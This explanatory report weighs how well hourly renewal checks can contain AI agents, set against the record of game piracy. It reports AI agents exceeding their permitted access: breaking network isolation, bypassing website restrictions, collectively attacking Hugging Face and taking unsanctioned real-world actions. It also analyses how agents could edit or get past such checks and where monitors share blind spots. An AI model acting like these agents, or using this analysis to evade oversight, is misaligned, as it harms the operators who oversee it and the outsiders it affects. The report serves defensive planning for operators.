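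Model developers now restrict such work. According to Landymore, Anthropic added instructions that forbid its models to rebuild existing games. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that the restrictions also affected legitimate developers and basic troubleshooting. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has safeguards that make it refuse advanced security tasks, such as demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Ordinary customers therefore can't count on the performance that SRE-Bench recorded.

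These refusals are a new obstacle, and they depend on the model's host. Kimi K3 has public weights, so people can run it without a host. It matched the top people on two small programs, which is little evidence of how it would do on a large protected one. But if a model with public weights reaches GPT-6 Astra's level, anyone who can pay for the machines to run it will have that skill.

### How much time a check in the agent's own code would buy

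All of these tests used compiled programs, most of them obfuscated to make them hard to read. An agent's scaffolding is often ordinary source code, with names and comments intact. For a coding agent that can reach those files, finding the renewal check is more like its everyday work than like reverse engineering. The results above would apply only if the operator compiled and obfuscated the check.

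The times are also short compared with how long people usually take to respond. Elastic's successful attempts at the first set of puzzles took between two and 25 minutes, Quarkslab's averaged about 45, and the best models in the human comparison took about 11. If a local check holds for only 45 minutes, staff who take a day to notice a missing renewal are too late. The operator needs an alarm that goes off at the first attempt, and something that can stop the agent before a person has read the alert.

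## How far the record of piracy applies to an AI agent

A game publisher has no access to a cracker's computer, so an alarm that goes off at the first attempt would be useless against him. An operator does have access to the machine its agent runs on, which favours the operator, but some other differences between the two cases favour the agent.

### Who controls the machine

Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* that a cracker controls his own computer and so can switch off even the operating system's defences. An intruder in ordinary network security starts with much less control, perhaps only unprivileged access to somebody else's computer through a web page.

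An agent normally starts in a position closer to a network intruder's than to a software cracker's. It has the account its operator gave it, on a machine that the operator can monitor, freeze or restore from a backup. The operator can run the check under a different account, make the check's files read-only and restrict the agent's network access, none of which a games publisher can do on a customer's PC. This control is probably the operator's largest advantage, but giving a coding agent administrator rights removes most of it.

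Operators can also judge defences such as account permissions better than a well-hidden check, because they can at least test whether the permissions work. Basile and colleagues note that network security has accepted ways to estimate how well a firewall works, while software protection has no agreed measure of strength. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (Schrittwieser, 2023) reviewed 571 papers on obfuscation and found no universally accepted way to evaluate it.

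### Access to the source code

An agent that can read its own scaffolding as ordinary source code skips most of the work of analysing compiled code. A cracker has to find the few compiled instructions that matter, which Basile and colleagues describe as an important and time-consuming step. They add that attackers commonly waste time on approaches that fail. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) studied professional security testers who attacked three protected applications, including a license manager, and who could adapt their tools and write new ones when needed.

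An agent's ability to read the check matters less than its ability to change it. If the agent can read the file but cannot write to it, access to the source mainly helps it look for mistakes in the check.

### Attempts that somebody sees

Basile and colleagues divide an attack into two phases, identifying a way in and then exploiting it. A cracker can complete the first phase offline on his own computer. The publisher sees nothing until the crack is in circulation, and even then may not learn who made it, as Denuvo found when it sued voices38. An AI agent can't practise in private like this unless it can reach a second machine or a copy of the check.

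Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. If nobody is watching, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If staff notice 30% of failed attempts and shut the agent down as soon as they notice one, the agent has only about a 6% chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts it is prepared to make.

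To derive this, let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *d* the chance that staff notice a failed one, and *S* the chance that the agent succeeds before they stop it. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails without anybody noticing with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which leaves the agent where it started, with the same chance *S* as before. In the remaining case, staff notice the failure and the attempts end. So

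*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*.

Moving the terms with *S* to one side gives *S* × [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)] = *p*. The part in square brackets multiplies out to *p* + *d* − *pd*, and therefore

*S* = *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*).

With the invented numbers, *S* is 0.02/0.314, or about 6.4%. The agent gets only about three attempts on average (1/0.314), so being as patient as a software cracker would help it little.

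The result changes a great deal with the agent's skill. These figures come from the same formula and are just as hypothetical:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Staff notice 10% of failures | Staff notice 30% | Staff notice 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| 20% | 71% | 45% | 22% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% | 91% |

An agent that usually succeeds on its first attempt leaves few failures to notice. The best model's results on protected programs suggest that an operator should take the bottom row seriously, at least for a check in code the agent can edit.

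Against such an agent, staff also have to notice successes. If they notice a share *s* of successful attempts in time to undo them, the agent's chance of a success that isn't undone falls to (1 − *s*) × *S*. With a 90% chance of success per attempt and 30% of failures noticed, an alarm that catches 95% of successes in time would reduce that chance from 97% to about 5%. An alert on any change to the file that contains the check might catch that many, provided the agent can't switch off the alert.

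### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, but an agent that learns from its failures will have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. A defender can counter this by changing the target. *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (2020) describes a system that frequently changes parts of a program while it is under attack, so what the attacker has learned may no longer apply.

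Agents can also learn from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the isolation between agents had failed in an OpenAI security test in July, and that about 1,200 of them communicated with one another before Hugging Face, a company many of them were attacking, cut off their access. For an operator with many agents, the risk depends heavily on whether the first alarm stops all of them or only the one that was caught. If 40 agents each have an independent 6.4% chance of success and staff stop only the one they catch, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 93%. If the first alarm stops all 40 and they make their attempts one after another, the chance is about 6%.

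Detection may not be independent either, because a monitor that misses one attempt will probably miss others like it. Suppose 30% of agents use a method that staff always notice when it fails, and 70% use one that staff never notice. The average detection rate is still 30%. But an agent whose failures go unnoticed has an 87% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, so the average chance of success across all agents is about 61%, instead of the 6% expected if detection were independent.

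Anthropic's monitors are a real example of a shared blind spot. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, a type that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. An operator adding a second monitor therefore gains more from one that works differently than from another copy of the first.

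Dependence between attempts can also help the operator. If a 2% success rate means that an agent can always break one check in fifty and never the other 49, then 100 attempts at the same check are no better than one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures clustered on particular programs in roughly this way, while those of the stronger GPT-6 Astra hardly did.

### Whether one break serves everyone

Because copies of a program are alike, an attack on one works on any other, as Anckaert, Jakubowski and Venkatesan observe in *Proteus*. Dr. Dobb's calls this "Break-Once, Run Everywhere". A publisher's check therefore has to withstand the best cracker in the world. An AI operator's check has to withstand only the agents that can reach it, because an agent that gets past its own check somewhere else doesn't release them.

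The advantage shrinks when many operators use the same scaffolding and the same model. Copies of a model have the same skills, so a method that works for one will probably occur to others. A published method could also end up in the training data of later models. Anckaert and colleagues propose giving every user a different copy of the program, and an operator could vary the check between agents in the same way. If the check is in a tool gateway, repairing the gateway is simpler, because there is only one copy and the operator has it.

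### The law and instructions

A lawsuit seems to have persuaded DenuvOwO to stop, though voices38 carried on. An agent has no savings to lose and can't go to prison, so the law affects it mainly through the people who run it, and they have reason to be careful.

An operator can also tell the agent what it may not do. Publishers tell crackers this too, with little success, but some models do respond. In a security exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had assumed was a permitted target. When Anthropic reran parts of that exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 was less responsive in a different exercise. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real didn't meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

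Developers can also train models to behave better, which software publishers could not do with crackers. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

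### What the agents were after

A cracker sets out to attack a check, perhaps for the reputation or because he dislikes copy protection, whereas an agent may have no interest in the check until it blocks a task.

Besides METR's account, two Anthropic reports from 2026 are relevant. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which the network isolation around its models' security tests had failed. It discovered them later by scanning records of the tests. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude bypassed access restrictions on real websites during Anthropic's own evaluations and everyday work. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the September incidents and their effects minimal. It still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed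 Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

The agents in these incidents may have been taking shortcuts in faulty tests, with no wish to escape anyone's control, and a good deal of evidence supports this reading. METR found that the agents that began cheating had usually received an accidentally impossible task, and that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In Anthropic's September cases, the models had been told to carry out an attack and had been told, falsely, that they had no internet access. They never departed from the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

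Anthropic took a similar view at first. Its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the cases it then knew about as closer to operational failures. In September the company withdrew that judgement because it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

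A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute is the best evidence against blaming the setup alone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by accident can't explain these cases. However, the model's usual security safeguards were turned off, and its task was to break into a simulated network.

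The shortcut reading is probably right about most of these agents, but that should reassure an operator only a little. An operator who stops the renewals halfway through a job obstructs the agent's task, and these agents misbehaved when their tasks were obstructed. Even an agent with no wish to survive could edit the check because it prevents the agent from finishing a report.

This reading suggests a remedy. One of Anthropic's four incidents began after the model had been unable to abandon its task. An operator can make stopping acceptable, for example by telling the agent that a lapsed renewal ends the job and by not scoring the interruption as a failure. No publisher ever had a comparable way to remove a cracker's reason for trying. Agents also differ in what they will take part in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the LessWrong version of METR's findings, quotes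 an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to join. More than 90% of the agents already on their shared message board did join the attack.

### What a single failure costs

A publisher can recover from a crack. By Volckmann's figures, a crack costs it almost nothing once the game has been out for twelve weeks. If each protected game had a 6% chance of being cracked early, a publisher would lose some launch sales on about one game in 16, and most publishers would be very happy with that.

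Basile and colleagues distinguish a key to a live broadcast, which may need to stay secret for only five minutes, from a master key that must never leak. The harm an agent does can likewise be temporary or permanent. Staff can restore deleted records from a backup and change a stolen password, but they can't recall customer data that the agent has sent elsewhere. They may also be unable to stop a copy of the agent running on a machine they don't know about. An operator who faces harm that can't be undone shouldn't be satisfied with 6%.

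Rambus' *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (2015) observes that most commercial protection systems fail catastrophically once somebody breaks one implementation, and argues that a good system has to survive a break and adapt. For an agent, this means limiting what it can reach even while its renewals are valid. A company can also learn from a failure that does limited damage, but it can't count on getting one. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

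### The hourly renewal in the agent's own code

The record of piracy applies most directly when the check is in code the agent can edit. The agent then has an advantage over most crackers, because it can read the source and has permission to change it. Staff may be able to watch the agent, but it may make only one attempt for them to notice. The check will stop an agent that staff have forgotten, or one that accepts the refusal, but it shouldn't count as containment for any other agent.

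Even a check that the agent can remove can help detect tampering. A separate program, running under an account the agent can't use, can compare the check's file with the original every few seconds and cut the agent's network connection if anything has changed. But the separate program is then what contains the agent, so the operator should test that program rather than try to make the check harder to remove.

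### The hourly renewal in a tool gateway

A tool gateway is the best of the three places for most operators. The agent can't edit the gateway, its failed requests leave a record on a machine it doesn't control, and the gateway can stop every agent after the first alarm. The detection formula also fits the gateway best. The gateway also protects things the agent can't replace, such as the customer database.

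The main danger is that the operator is wrong about what the agent can reach. In Anthropic's September cases, a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and the company didn't find one January incident until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and missed a set in which the models also had internet access. An operator should try the forbidden connections from the agent's machine before starting the agent and after every change to the network.

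The people who wrote replacement servers for games imitated the original servers without breaking into them. The piracy record therefore gives little reason to expect an agent to get through the gateway quickly if it has no other route to the gateway's tools.

### The hourly renewal at the model's host

Withholding a hosted model stops the agent's reasoning wherever its scaffolding is running. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed that a host can withhold a model from all its customers at once. The host also receives every request, so it can watch the agent more closely than any publisher could watch a cracker.

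That case also showed that a company whose agents depend on a model may have no part in deciding when the model stops. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. to demand that it disable both models within about 90 minutes, and the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

This version is a good way to stop an agent only if the agent can't reach another adequate model, so it works best behind the same network restrictions as the gateway. If an operator can implement only one of the two, the gateway is the better choice, because a substitute model can do little harm to a database it can't open.

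### Evidence that would settle the remaining disputes

The largest unknown is how often agents would try to get past a lapsed renewal during ordinary work. Existing figures depend heavily on the test. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved six runs among those 141,000 records, or about one in 23,500. In the UK institute's test, the rate was about one in five. The two counts use different thresholds, and many of the runs behind the lower figure probably had no internet access, so neither predicts what an office agent would do. Nobody seems to have published a direct experiment, which would give agents normal jobs, stop their renewals partway through, and compare agents told that stopping is acceptable with agents told nothing.

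A second experiment could measure the quantities in the formula. The same agents would have to attack the same check many times, with the operator's real monitoring running and the staff not knowing when the attacks would come. Researchers could then see whether later attempts go better and whether the monitors keep missing the same attempts. METR's investigation couldn't supply these numbers because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

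Better records of real incidents would help show why agents misbehave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and have the most serious cases investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to establish what drove the behaviour and how training produced it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) already rates incidents on separate scales for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to avoid detection. If agents conceal their overreach more as they improve, operators will have to assume a lower detection rate for the agents most likely to succeed. Companies' logs would need to include attempts that a check or monitor stopped, because successful attempts alone can't show how often the defences worked.
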